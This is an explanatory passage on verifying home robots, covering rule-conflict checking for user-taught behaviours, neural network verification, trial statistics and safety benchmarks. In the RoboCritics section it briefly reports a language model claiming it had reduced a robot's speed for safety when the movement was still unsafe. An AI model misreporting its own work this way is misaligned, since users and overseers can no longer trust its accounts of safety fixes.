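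Lestingi, Bersani and Rossi, in *Model-Driven Development of Service Robot Applications Dealing with Uncertain Human Behavior*, tried to correct such omissions by learning from records of what people do. In their first model, a person could only stand or walk. When told to stop, she did so with a fixed probability, and she might also stop without being told. The researchers then simulated one hospital scenario 5,407 times, with people who also ran, sat down, carried loads and walked in uncomfortable heat or cold. A learning program used the records of these simulations to build a new model with five times as many states for the person.

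They tested both models on scenarios that had played no part in the learning, with a human user again controlling the simulated people. In these three, a robot serves doctors and patients:

| Scenario and time limit | First model | Learned model | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One doctor and one patient, 600 seconds | 95% ± 5 | 79.3% ± 5 | 74% |
| A different job for such a pair, 580 seconds | 95% ± 5 | 75.3% ± 5 | 81% |
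| Two doctors and two patients, 1,500 seconds | 93.7% ± 5 | 74.1% ± 5 | 80% |

The first model greatly underestimated late finishes because it left out tiring activities. The robot's controller tells people to rest when they are too tired, so more fatigue means more delays. An administrator who relied on the first estimate for the 600-second job would have expected about one late finish in twenty, when the true figure was about one in four.

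The "± 5" does not account for this error because it covers only random variation in the simulation. More runs would have narrowed the margin without correcting the estimate. The learned model's estimates were closer in every scenario and for every time limit, though all three observed rates in the table still fall just outside its margins. That may be chance, since each observed rate comes from only about 100 runs and has its own margin of nearly ten points.

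Learning still requires judgement. The program learns which activities occur and how quickly each one tires people, but not how likely each activity is, which Lestingi and colleagues leave for future work. The training records also came from simulated people, so if the researchers never thought of someone lying down on the corridor floor, the program had no example of it to learn from.

### Ranges in place of single figures

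Engineers can also measure some probabilities directly. *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (2025) treats these as external parameters, which engineers infer from data instead of fixing in advance. In its example of a robot that helps someone dress, one parameter is the probability that a neural network correctly recognises that the person is content.

A success rate measured in other homes can mislead an engineer who puts it into a model. Figure's robot succeeded in 40% of its attempts to tidy toys across 30 homes. Attempts in the same home probably tended to succeed or fail together, so the rate in a particular house with deep carpets or a low sofa could be far from 40%.

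Where the data are thin, an engineer can give each probability a range and have the checker find the lowest and highest results that any values in those ranges allow. A model of this kind is known as an interval Markov chain. The reminder robot shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that the 0.9 came from 50 reminders given while the resident was awake, of which she heard 45, and that the 2% came from a log of 50 days, on one of which she slept throughout. The 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals are:

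| Quantity | Single figure | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Hears a reminder when awake | 0.9 | 0.782 to 0.967 |
| Asleep throughout | 0.02 | 0.0005 to 0.107 |
| Hears at least one of three reminders | 0.979 | 0.884 to 0.999 |

The 99% requirement fails when the checker uses single figures. When it uses ranges, the requirement holds for some values and fails for others, so 50 days of data are not enough to determine whether it is met. A requirement of 85% would hold throughout the range.

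The ranges also show which measurement to improve. If the chance of sleep were known to be 2%, the uncertainty about her hearing would leave the result between 0.970 and 0.980. Almost all the rest of the uncertainty comes from having seen her sleep through the reminders only once, so the engineer should spend the next few months logging when she sleeps rather than testing her hearing.

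## Checking behaviours that people teach as rules

If a resident sleeps through the reminders to take her tablets, the robot needs to remind her at a different time. Her daughter may notice the problem on a single visit, but she can't write database queries, and an engineer can't visit every house whenever somebody's habits change. The Hertfordshire team therefore built TeachMe, a program that lets residents, relatives and carers add behaviours to the Care-O-bot themselves. Each addition changes the software that the Liverpool group had checked.

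### What the robot should do, and when

Saunders, Syrdal and colleagues (2016), in *Teach Me–Show Me*, describe the TeachMe program, which runs on a laptop. Suppose a resident's daughter wants the robot to remind her mother to take a tablet at 5 p.m. She selects her mother's current location as the robot's destination and presses the "learn it" button, then types the sentence the robot should speak and presses the button again. To choose when the robot should do this, she can use events in the house, the positions of the robot and the resident, or a diary, where she enters 17:00. TeachMe then displays the whole behaviour for her to review, and she presses a last button to add it to the robot's database.

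The daughter has given one instruction, but TeachMe stores two behaviours:

- If it is 5 p.m. or later and the reminder is due, go to the resident, speak, and record that the reminder is no longer due.
- If it is between midnight and 5 p.m. and the reminder is not due, record that it is due.

Without the second behaviour, the robot would give the reminder only once. TeachMe fills in these details from a template, which limits what people can create but spares them from managing flags. The stored result has the same readable form as the fridge alert, so a program can compare it with the robot's other behaviours.

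TeachMe gives all taught behaviours the same priority, so its users never have to think about the scheduler. However, two taught behaviours tie whenever their guards are true at the same time. Technicians who install the robot use a different interface, where they can set priorities.

In the first study of TeachMe, 20 people who had never programmed a computer each taught the robot three behaviours of increasing difficulty and tried them out. They gave the program a mean score of 79.75 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-question form on which 68 is about average. All 20 thought they would be able to teach the robot, although an experimenter had sat beside them and helped when asked. Older participants gave lower scores, and Saunders and colleagues suggest the system may suit carers and relatives better than old people. TeachMe did not yet warn users about conflicts between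 behaviours.

### Why a new behaviour needs a new check

Suppose an engineer has proved that the robot never speaks between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. One of its users then teaches it to announce when the fridge is open, and her mother gets some milk at 3 a.m. The proof is still correct for the old rules, but the robot now runs a different set.

A new behaviour can also break a property of an old, unchanged one. For example, a taught behaviour may run when the robot would otherwise have gone to the kitchen. Some properties would hold whatever behaviours were added. For instance, the tray would still go up once the robot starts to raise it, because nothing can interrupt that behaviour. But an engineer has to recheck each property, or at least find a reason why it is unaffected, before relying on it again.

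The Liverpool group already had most of the tools needed to recheck the robot's rules after people changed them. CRutoN could generate a new model from the changed rules, and NuSMV had needed only seconds to check each property. The checks would get harder as people taught the robot more, since each diary reminder adds two new flags.

Koay, Webster and colleagues (2021), in *Use and usability of software verification methods to detect behaviour interference*, give a different reason for not running a full model check: they did not know how to explain a counterexample to a resident. Every state in a NuSMV counterexample has values for the robot's location, light, flags and current step. Someone who wanted to know why the robot no longer comes to the sofa would have to work out which of these values mattered.

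A behaviour that a user has just taught the robot has no written requirements, so it is unclear which properties to check. Koay and colleagues propose, as future work, two properties that a program could generate automatically. The first is that the new behaviour's guard can become true, and the second is that the behaviour runs at some point when its guard is true.

The Behaviour Checker, a simpler tool built for the study, compares the guard and priority of each new behaviour with those of every existing one, without exploring any runs. This takes less than a second for the whole database, so TeachMe can warn people while they are still at the laptop.

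### Four kinds of conflict

The Behaviour Checker treats a guard as a set of conditions that must all be true. In the table, P(b) is the set of conditions in behaviour b's guard, and π(b) is b's priority. If P(b₁) ⊆ P(b₂), every condition in b₁'s guard also appears in b₂'s, so b₁'s guard holds whenever b₂'s does.

| Conflict | Guards | Priorities | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| b₁ overrides b₂ | P(b₁) ⊆ P(b₂) | π(b₁) > π(b₂) | The scheduler never chooses b₂ |
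| b₁ interferes with b₂ | P(b₁) ⊆ P(b₂) | π(b₁) = π(b₂) | Whenever b₂ could run, b₁ may run instead |
| b₁ potentially overrides b₂ | P(b₂) ⊆ P(b₁) | π(b₁) > π(b₂) | b₁ runs instead of b₂ if b₁'s extra conditions are also true |
| b₁ potentially interferes with b₂ | P(b₂) ⊆ P(b₁) | π(b₁) = π(b₂) | b₁ may run instead of b₂ if b₁'s extra conditions are also true |

Koay and colleagues illustrate the first two with an open fridge. Behaviour 24 sends the robot to the kitchen if the fridge door is open. Behaviour 37 sends the robot to the sofa if the fridge door is open and someone is sitting there, so that it can tell them. If behaviour 24 has priority 30 and behaviour 37 has priority 10, behaviour 24 always overrides behaviour 37, and the robot never carries out behaviour 37.

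Behaviour 24 interferes with behaviour 37 if both have priority 10. The robot goes to the kitchen when the sofa is empty, but when someone is on the sofa it may run either behaviour, because the order of tied behaviours is random. The daughter's new behaviour could therefore pass her test in the afternoon and fail the next day.

If the priorities are swapped, so that behaviour 37 has 30 and behaviour 24 has 10, behaviour 37 potentially overrides behaviour 24. This is probably what the household wants. The robot normally goes to the kitchen, but makes an exception if there is someone on the sofa to tell. A warning here would be a false alarm. Swapping the priorities is also the obvious way to fix the original conflict, but people using TeachMe have no control over priorities, so they have to rewrite one of the guards instead.

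When the Behaviour Checker finds that one behaviour overrides another, it has in effect proved that the second can never be chosen. This proof needs no model of the environment, because it holds whatever the resident and the sensors do. A potential conflict is much weaker evidence, because the definitions do not require that the extra conditions can ever be true. Some of these warnings will therefore concern situations that never arise.

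A warning can also identify the wrong behaviour. Koay and colleagues give an example with three behaviours and abstract conditions, which could stand for the following:

| Behaviour | Guard | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| A | The kettle is on | 70 |
| B | The kettle is on, the fridge is open and someone is in the kitchen | 50 |
| C (new) | The fridge is open | 0 |

Koay and colleagues point out a conflict between B and C because, by the definitions, B potentially overrides C. But A overrides B, so B never runs and can't block C. A can block C, since it runs first whenever the kettle is on and the fridge is open. The checker reports no conflict between A and C because their guards have no condition in common. If the user deleted B, the warning would disappear but C would be blocked just as often.

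### Ethel's kettle and fridge

In the Robot House, Koay and colleagues tested the warnings on 20 people aged 26 to 69, eight of whom had programmed robots before. Each participant wore a white lab coat and played a newly hired technician at a fictitious care-robot company. After some practice, they followed instructions from a relative of "Ethel", an old woman who supposedly lived in the house, to set up the Care-O-bot for her.

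The researchers had planted two conflicts in the instructions:

- When the kettle is on, the robot should go to the kitchen entrance and raise its tray. It should also ask whether Ethel is making tea and go to the sofa.
- When the fridge door is open, the robot should go to the kitchen entrance and raise its tray. It should also say that the door is open.

The participants taught the robot the two halves of each instruction as separate behaviours. These had identical guards and equal priorities, so the robot might perform one and never the other. Ten people had the Behaviour Checker on for the kettle conflict and off for the fridge conflict, and the other ten had the reverse. When the checker found a conflict, the screen showed the two behaviours and the conditions they shared, and the participant could change or delete a behaviour or ignore the warning. Participants then tested their behaviours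 on the real robot, whether or not the checker had been on.

They filled in a questionnaire after each part. The last two questions used a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("yes, definitely").

| Question | With the checker | Without it | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability, out of 100 | 80.1 | 78.4 | No notable difference |
| Did the system help resolve inconsistencies in the instructions? | 4.0 | 3.3 | 0.60 |
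| Did it help you understand how behaviours can interfere? | 4.45 | 3.8 | 0.57 |

The last two differences were statistically significant, and Koay and colleagues call them moderate in size. With the checker, 15 of the 20 said the system had probably or definitely helped them resolve inconsistencies, compared with 9 without it. The warnings did not make TeachMe harder to use, which matters because people might switch off warnings that did.

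These answers are opinions about the system. Koay and colleagues do not report how many people noticed each conflict or removed it, so someone who misunderstood the warning but found it reassuring would count as a success. Even with the checker off, 14 of the 20 said TeachMe had helped them understand interference. The ten people who started without the checker gave this question an average of 4.0 before they had seen any warnings. They had probably learned from watching the robot fail to do what they had just taught it. Trying a behaviour on the robot is a good way to find a conflict that shows up at once, but few people would test an unusual combination of conditions, such as the bell ringing on a Thursday with the fridge open.

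Koay and colleagues found no significant effect of technical background. On the question about understanding interference, the checker raised the average answer by 0.75 among people who had programmed robots and by 0.58 among those who had not. With eight people in one group and twelve in the other, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Both planted conflicts were also the easiest kind, with identical guards. The results suggest that people without technical training may be able to understand these warnings, but they don't show that such people could sort out a conflict among three or four behaviours.

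The two conflicts need different repairs, which the checker can't suggest because it doesn't analyse the actions. The kettle instructions contradict each other, since one sends the robot to the kitchen and the other sends it to the sofa, so somebody has to ask the relative which was meant. The fridge instructions are compatible. The robot could go to the kitchen entrance, raise its tray and announce the open door, but it doesn't, only because the user entered two behaviours instead of one. A button to merge the two behaviours would help more than a button to delete one of them.

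### Conflicts that comparing guards does not detect

Three hypothetical additions to the robot's rules would produce no warning at all.

Two behaviours can have guards that partly overlap. Suppose one behaviour sends the robot to the sofa if the fridge is open and someone is sitting there, and a new one sends it to the kitchen if the fridge is open and the kettle is on. Neither guard contains the other, so the Behaviour Checker finds no conflict. But if a resident puts the kettle on, leaves the fridge open and sits on the sofa to wait, both guards are true. The behaviours have equal priority, so the scheduler may keep choosing the same one while all three conditions last.

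A more thorough comparison could detect this by checking whether two guards can ever be true at the same time. But most of them can. For example, a doorbell can ring while almost anything else is going on. With 31 behaviours there are 465 pairs to compare, so the check would produce a long list of warnings that residents would soon learn to ignore. Koay and colleagues' definitions keep the warnings few, which is sensible as long as nobody takes the absence of a warning to mean that there is no conflict.

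In the second case, one behaviour changes a flag that another reads. The daughter wants to know if her mother goes to bed without having had her five o'clock reminder, so she teaches the robot to text her if the reminder is due and someone is in bed. She is thinking of ten at night, but just after midnight the second behaviour from TeachMe's template marks the next day's reminder as due. Her mother is in bed by then, so the daughter gets a text every night, even when the robot gave the reminder on time.

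No guard here contains another, and the fault lies in an action, which the Behaviour Checker doesn't examine. Researchers have studied such links between rules for years in smart homes, where residents write similar rules for lights, heating and locks. *TAPInspector* (2021), a verification tool, distinguishes conflicting commands from cases where one rule activates another, interrupts its action or makes its condition false, which it calls "condition blocking". The Care-O-bot's fridge alert causes condition blocking when it deletes an order to go to the sofa. *A Survey on Conflict Detection in IoT-based Smart Homes* (2023) describes how several rules can also form a chain or a loop, so comparing two at a time may not be enough even if the comparison includes actions.

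The third addition is dangerous even though it conflicts with no other behaviour. Someone teaches the robot to lower its tray when the television turns off. No other behaviour refers to the television being off, so the checker finds no problem. If there is a cup of tea on the tray, it may spill into the resident's lap.

A full model check could find all three faults, but only under certain conditions:

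| Fault | What the model check would need |
|---|---|
| One of two partly overlapping behaviours never gets its turn | A model that tries every order among behaviours of equal priority |
| The robot texts the daughter after midnight | A model that includes the time of day, and a requirement about when messages may go out |
| The robot lowers a loaded tray | A requirement that it never does so, and a model in which people can put things on the tray |

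CRutoN's default settings would not meet the first condition, because they give tied behaviours a fixed order. Both properties that Koay and colleagues propose to generate automatically would hold for the text message, because every night the behaviour's guard becomes true and the behaviour runs. The tray requirement would also pass in the model that Gainer prints, where the tray is always empty. If somebody taught the robot to wait outside the bathroom door at night, where a sleepy resident could trip over it, model checking would not detect the hazard unless an engineer had already required clear doorways.

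The labels people give to activities also make rules harder to check. TeachMe's companion program, Show Me, lets a resident demonstrate an activity such as preparing food, then sets a flag whenever the sensor readings suggest with more than 50% confidence that it is happening again. A guard that requires "preparing food" and one that requires "the microwave is on" may nearly always be true together, but a check that compares names treats them as unrelated. Koay and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with "in the morning" and "between 10 and 11", and suggest using programs that can reason about time, space and logical implication instead of matching conditions one by one.

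### Links that are in the house and not in the rules

Comparing every action with every guard would still miss some conflicts. *SHACR* (Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan, 2026) gives an example with three household rules. A robot vacuum cleans on a schedule. A motion sensor in the hall sets a flag that means someone is at home. The front door unlocks in the daytime when that flag is set. Each rule is reasonable on its own, but if the vacuum passes through the hall in the daytime while the flat is empty, it sets off the motion sensor and the front door unlocks.

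The text of the rules doesn't connect the vacuum to the sensor, so SHACR stores the rules in a graph with the devices, the rooms and the physical effects of each device. One link records that a running vacuum can trigger the motion sensor, which lets a program follow the path from the cleaning schedule to the unlocked door. A language model uses the graph to explain the conflict and propose a repair, and a person must approve any change.

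Marghalani and colleagues tested SHACR on 203 rules for 70 flats. They measured its accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of real conflicts that a system finds with the share of its warnings that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect system. The language model scored 0.59 without the graph and 0.79 with it. A few worked examples raised the score with the graph to 0.95 but barely improved the score without it. This is strong evidence for including the layout of the house in a check, but it is well short of a proof, because the system still misclassified some rules and can follow a physical link only if the graph contains it.

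A model checker could find the unlocked door even if the model left out the vacuum. If the motion sensor can change at any moment, as the sensors in the Care-O-bot's NuSMV model can, the door will unlock in some run while nobody is at home. However, the counterexample would show only a sensor firing in an empty hall, which an engineer might dismiss as unrealistic. The graph shows how the vacuum can trigger the sensor.

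Houses also change when nobody edits a rule, as when someone moves a lamp to another socket or a relative comes to stay. *SAFECHAIN* (2019) repeats the check whenever the state of the house changes, or every second, using a simple model that it keeps adjusting to current conditions. Frequent checks reduce the need to predict everything in advance, but the model checker has to be very fast and may find a fault only shortly before it matters.

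### Showing the result to someone who doesn't program

Most tools for this purpose don't attempt a proof. With *SHRIMP* (2026), users write a robot's plan in ordinary language, see it broken down into the robot's basic actions and watch it in simulation. Participants in a study felt the breakdown gave them more control and made the system easier to follow. They could notice a missing step this way, but a simulation shows only the situation the user set up.

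*RoboCritics* (Kim, White and colleagues, 2026) adds automatic checks to the simulation. A language model writes a program for a robot arm from the user's description, and five "critics" check the simulated movement for collisions, excessive speed, places where a hand could get trapped and similar hazards. The user can press a button to send a warning back to the language model, which rewrites the program. The Care-O-bot's rules represent a movement as a single step, so they don't show these hazards. Critics would therefore complement a check of the decision layer.

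The 18 participants each programmed three tasks, half of the participants with the critics and half without. On a ten-point scale of program quality, those with critics averaged 6.8 against 5.6 on the easiest task and 6.7 against 5.4 on the second. On the hardest, making breakfast, the averages were 5.6 and 3.9, but scores varied so much that the difference may be due to chance. The critics calculated the scores, so the higher figures partly reflect that participants had dealt with the critics' warnings. Robotics experts had not checked whether the critics' judgements were right.

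In a separate test, Kim and colleagues put the critics' rules into the language model's instructions and let it review its own code. The average score over three tasks was 6.3, compared with 7.7 when the critics examined the movement. The model often wrote that it had reduced the speed for safety when the movement was still unsafe. Users can be uncritical too. One participant admitted to "just being kind of lazy" and pressing the repair button again until the code worked.

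Model checkers are also built into tools for people who are not verification specialists. *Authoring and Verifying Human-Robot Interactions* (Porfirio, Sauppé and colleagues, 2018) presents RoVer, in which a designer arranges blocks such as a greeting, a question or handing over a parcel. The model checker PRISM checks the design in the background. If it finds a fault, RoVer describes it in a plain sentence, for instance that the interaction does not end with a farewell. For some faults, RoVer also marks the part of the design responsible.

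Nine students, all with at least a semester of programming, tried RoVer. The five who received this feedback judged the number of errors in their designs more accurately than the other four, but did not find or fix them significantly faster. The group is too small and too technical to represent household residents. The design is still instructive because it avoids the problem that stopped Koay and colleagues. RoVer's developers wrote the requirements in advance, so they could also write an English sentence for each. An engineer could do the same for a home robot with a few dozen requirements. TeachMe could then show the daughter a warning that her new behaviour may make the robot speak at night, though she would still need help to find out when and why.

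Residents may want to add their own requirements, which nobody can write in advance. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) lets users state rules in ordinary language. A language model fits each rule to a template, turns it into temporal logic and translates it back into English for the user to confirm. Another language model writes a plan, such as a week's schedule, and PRISM checks it against these rules. Twelve people rated the full system more useful and satisfying than the language model alone. When the step in which users confirm the rules was removed, five participants gave up after at most two attempts because the system had misinterpreted them.

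A formula can be wrong even after the user has confirmed its English version. One of VeriPlan's templates turns "there is a dinner party on Wednesday at 6 p.m." into a formula that, on its most natural reading, requires that once it is Wednesday at six, a dinner party *eventually* takes place. A plan with the party on Friday would pass. VeriPlan also lets users set how strict each rule is, and the lower the setting, the more likely the system is to leave the rule out of the check. In a scenario about escorting patients through a hospital, one participant chose a setting of 70% for the rule that nobody may travel unescorted. PRISM could then have approved a plan without testing that rule.

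Ten of the twelve participants wanted VeriPlan to suggest repairs as well as list the rules a plan had broken. *From Facts to Foils* (2025) describes a method that could help in homes run by rules. It finds the smallest change that would have led to the outcome the user wanted. For the Care-O-bot, the explanation might be that the robot would have come to the sofa if the fridge had been shut. This is much easier to understand than a list of states, and it points towards a repair. However, the method explains one event after it has happened and does not search for other events that might happen.

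The most capable of these tools are still for engineers. BehaVerify, the translator for behaviour trees, now displays counterexamples in a graphical viewer and keeps them shorter by treating a whole tick as one step. But Serbinowska and colleagues expect its users to write requirements in temporal logic and sums in the form "(add, 1, 2)". For a household today, it would probably be most practical to compare guards immediately, while the daughter is at the laptop, and run a full model check before the robot starts using the new behaviour. If a property that used to hold now fails, the behaviour can stay switched off until an engineer has explained the counterexample to her.

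## Skills learned from demonstrations

With TeachMe, the daughter can combine actions that engineers have already programmed, such as driving to a room or speaking a sentence. She cannot use it to teach the robot to fold a blouse, because nobody can write down how the fingers should move for every way a blouse can land on a bed. The home robots of 2025 and 2026 learn such skills by imitation. People perform the task while sensors record them, and a training program adjusts a neural network until it produces similar movements. The trained network is called a learned policy.

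### How imitation works

A demonstration is a recording that pairs what the cameras and joint sensors registered at each moment with the movement the person made next. The person often steers the robot's own arms by remote control. Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, describe a policy built by the company Physical Intelligence. Training adjusts the network's weights to make this quantity as large as possible, on average, over the recordings:

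log π(*next movements* | *recent observations*, *prompt*)

Here π(…) is the probability that the network gives to the recorded movements. The formula rewards matching the demonstrator's movements and has no term for whether the tea spilled.

Small errors can build up. If the gripper drifts a centimetre from where any demonstrator held it, the training data has no example of what to do next, and the robot's next movement is likely to be worse. Developers therefore also train the network on recoveries from such errors and on the robot's own attempts.

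π0.7 is a vision-language-action model (VLA). Its developers started with a network already trained on pictures and text, so it could connect the word "mug" with the look of a mug before it had any robot data. They then trained it to produce movements. It has about 5 billion weights, of which 860 million belong to the part that generates movements. The prompt contains the instruction and can also include labels for speed, quality (from 1 to 5) and mistakes. The labels allow Ai and colleagues to train on failed attempts as well as good ones, and then request top quality when the robot is working.

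Getting a policy to work is harder in a new home than in the laboratory because, as Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) points out, every home has different objects in different places. One solution is to collect more data in the new home. *DREAM* (2026) describes a way to do this without remote control. Software builds a virtual copy of the workspace from a short video, plans movements in the copy and uses them to train the policy further.

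Other companies try to make such local training unnecessary by recording people in a large number of homes. Figure's *Project Go-Big* announced a partnership with a property company that owns more than 100,000 residential units. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that Figure's robot completed 56% of its attempts in the trial in 30 rented homes, compared with 9% for a model trained without the recordings of people.

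Sunday, which makes a home robot called Memo, tested how earlier training on recordings of people affects a model's ability to fold clothes (*ACT-2 Preview*, 2026). It gave several models the same final training in folding. The model without the earlier training folded 96% of garments in familiar settings and 14% in unfamiliar ones. The model trained on all the recordings folded 100% in both. Each figure is based on 50 attempts.

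### No guard to read

When the Care-O-bot fails to report an open fridge, an engineer can look up the behaviour and read its guard. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a network that uses camera images, fingertip pressure and the position of the robot's body to control every joint from the legs to the fingers. If that robot shut a microwave door on a cat, an engineer could not look up the reason in a database. The network's weights produce each movement jointly, and no identifiable group of them represents "the door's path is clear", so a tool like the Behaviour Checker would have nothing to compare.

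But a trained network is still a fixed formula, even if a very long one, and mathematicians can prove things about formulas.

### Proving a property of a small network

Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) describe the general form of the verification problem in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*. An engineer specifies a set of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, and a program determines whether any of those inputs leads to a forbidden output. If none does, the property holds.

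A hypothetical network small enough to check by hand sets a robot's speed as a share of its top speed. One input is the distance *d* to the nearest obstacle, in metres. The other is a signal *z* between −1 and 1 from the rest of the software, with higher values in favour of driving on. The network has two internal units:

- h₁ = max(0, d + z)
- h₂ = max(0, z − d)
- speed = h₁ − h₂

The robot must never exceed half speed when an obstacle is within 20 cm, whatever the signal. To check this, the engineer lets *d* range from 0 to 0.2 and *z* from −1 to 1, and works out how large each unit can get. The sum *d* + *z* is at most 1.2, so *h*₁ lies between 0 and 1.2. The difference *z* − *d* is at most 1, so *h*₂ lies between 0 and 1. The speed is then between −1 and 1.2.

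Since 1.2 is above 0.5, this does not prove the requirement, but it does not refute it either. A speed of 1.2 would need *z* to be 1 for the first unit and no more than 0.2 for the second. Splitting the range of *z* at 0.2 removes the problem:

- If *z* is at most 0.2, h₁ is at most 0.4 and h₂ is at least 0, so the speed is at most 0.4.
- If *z* is at least 0.2, neither sum is negative and the "max" has no effect. The speed is (d + z) − (z − d) = 2d, which is again at most 0.4.

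The requirement holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 contest for neural network verifiers, uses the same two ideas on a larger scale. It passes formulas as well as numbers through the network, so that terms like *z* can cancel, and it splits the problem when the bounds are too loose.

Splitting can take a lot of computation. Each unit of this type is either at zero or above it, so two units give up to four cases and 64 units give up to 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion. Good bounds eliminate most cases, but no known method is fast on every network.

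The size limit also depends on how wide a range of inputs the engineer wants to cover. The contest's benchmarks include VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. But *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical problem as showing that no change to a single image below a small threshold alters its classification. It also notes that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but real processors round numbers, so it is wise to leave a margin below any limit. π0.7 is more than 30 times the size of VGG-16, and each movement it makes changes the next image it receives. Corsi and colleagues judge that VLAs are far beyond the reach of existing verifiers.

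Corsi and colleagues verify only the small network that chooses the robot's actions. A large model interprets the images and the instruction and passes the small network a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1. The small network, which has two layers of 32 units, combines this list with readings from simple sensors. The property must hold for every possible list, just as the speed limit above held for every *z*, so it must hold even when the large model misreads the scene. They could certify large parts of the small network's input range, but not all of it, and their certificates allow a small probability of error.

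This works only for requirements that can be stated in terms of the simple sensors' readings. In the indoor experiments, those readings were 11 laser distances covering the half-circle in front of the robot. They can't show whether there is tea on the tray. They could also miss a chair leg half a metre away, because the beams, if evenly spread, would be roughly 15 cm apart there.

### "A person is in the way"

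An engineer can easily write "an obstacle is within 20 cm" as a condition on *d*, but writing "a person is in the way" as a condition on an image is much harder. Even a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and the engineer would need a formula that picks out exactly the combinations that show a person in the robot's path. The formula would have to include someone under a blanket and a hand at the edge of the picture, but exclude a portrait on the wall.

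Engineers can define a small region around one photograph, for instance by letting every pixel become slightly lighter or darker, which covers camera noise. But if a person in the photograph moves 10 cm to the left, many pixels along their outline change completely, and the new image falls outside the region. A proof for thousands of such regions could still leave out most of what a robot sees in a living room.

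*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) notes that verification lacks a formula for turning the state of the world into a camera image, and substitutes a trained network that generates the image. An engineer can then state a condition about positions and trace its consequences through the generated image to the robot's action. The proof covers only generated images, so if the network never produces an image of a person under a blanket, the proof does not cover that case.

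### What 300 successful trials show

Without a proof, engineers can run the robot many times and count the failures. Suppose a robot completes 300 trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A higher rate would make it even less likely, so the engineers can state with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the general upper limit after *n* trials without a failure as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

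| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures this allows at 50 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 7 a day |
| 50 | 5.8% | 3 a day |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1 every two days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 every 20 days |
| 55,000 | 0.005% | 1 a year |

One failure every two days might be tolerable if the robot drops socks, but not if it spills tea. Researchers also seldom run as many as 300 trials. According to *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), practical constraints often limit tests of robots that handle objects to between 10 and 60 trials.

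In Sunday's unusually large test, the robot Memo successfully folded and stacked clothes in 778 of 785 attempts (99.1%), in homes it had not encountered in training. This result supports a failure rate below about 1.7% at 95% confidence. Sunday fixed the scoring rules in advance and stated which garments it included, so the result is much easier to interpret than a demonstration video. The figures for individual garments are less certain. The robot folded all seven sleeveless tops, but seven successes are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 35%.

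These limits apply only to conditions like those in the test. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) treats the tested environments as random draws from a larger collection, and its guarantee applies to the average over that collection. If a robot was tested only on beds in tidy rooms, the guarantee does not cover cluttered rooms.

The trials must also be independent. Suppose the 300 successes came from 10 attempts in each of 30 homes, and that in any given home the robot either always succeeds or always fails. The engineer then has only 30 independent results, and the robot could always fail in up to 9.5% of homes. More attempts in the same 30 homes would not reduce that figure.

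### Finished tasks and unsafe movements

A success rate counts finished tasks, and a robot can finish a task dangerously. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, measured how often this happens in simulation. They wrote safety requirements in a temporal logic for measured quantities, for example:

G (*carrying* → *tilt* ≤ 15°)

Such a formula shows whether a requirement was met and by what margin. If the cup tips to 20°, which is 5° past the limit, the margin is −5°. Other requirements limit contact force to 200 newtons and forbid the robot from pushing a neighbouring object more than 5 mm.

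Fan and colleagues tested nine policies on 18 types of kitchen task, with 900 runs each. Depending on the policy, between 38% and 56% of the successful runs broke at least one requirement. Policies that succeeded more often were no safer. Among five that the researchers tested under the same conditions, success rates ranged from 43% to 82%, but the share of runs with no violation was about 50% for all five.

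Some of these violations are trivial, such as nudging a salt cellar by 6 mm. In one task, moving something from a drawer to the counter, every successful run of every policy broke a requirement, so the requirement may not suit the task. But on average, in 4.5% of all the kitchen runs, the robot finished the task but either broke a limit severely, typically by reaching twice its value, or its arm hit itself. The simulated kitchens contained no people, so the study did not measure injury rates.

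Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Jump In*, examined situations where the robot should not do the task at all. They built 91 simulated scenes in which carrying out the instruction would cause harm, and 12 similar scenes without a hazard. In 34 of the harmful scenes, the request sounds ordinary and only the camera image shows the danger, such as closing a microwave while a cat is in the path of the door. In the other harmful scenes, the wording hints at the harm or states it outright, as in putting a knife on a baby. The simulator recorded whether the dangerous event happened. The researchers tested five released policies. For three of them, they also tested a version they had trained further on demonstrations with the same kinds of objects and movements but no hazards.

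| Policy | Runs that caused harm, as released | After training on hazard-free demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 1.1% | 11.0% |
| π0 | 2.0% | 13.8% |
| π0.5 | 19.0% | 34.6% |

The released policies look safer mainly because they could rarely do the tasks. Extra training made them more capable, but they also completed more of the harmful tasks. Only the released OpenVLA ever stayed still when there was a hazard, in 4.4% of runs. It also failed every task in the safe scenes, so the hazard was probably not why it stayed still.

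Training on carefully chosen demonstrations did not help either. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) describes a set of 19,700 collision-free demonstrations. A version of π0.5 from that project caused harm in 20.9% of Chang and colleagues' runs, slightly more than the ordinary version. Demonstrations of reaching around a vase teach a robot how to avoid hitting it, but not when to leave the microwave open.

Chang and colleagues attribute the problem to imitation itself, because demonstrations of completed tasks include no examples of someone declining a task. A developer could record people who receive an instruction, see the cat and decline to act. This would give the policy refusals to imitate, but the developer would first have to identify the hazards, as Winikoff's analysts did.

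### Copying a careless demonstration

Suppose the daughter shows the robot how to clear the table, and she passes a mug of hot tea over her mother's lap because that is the shortest route. She is watching her mother and would stop if her mother moved. The robot may learn the route without learning to watch and stop, which would still earn a perfect score under the training formula.

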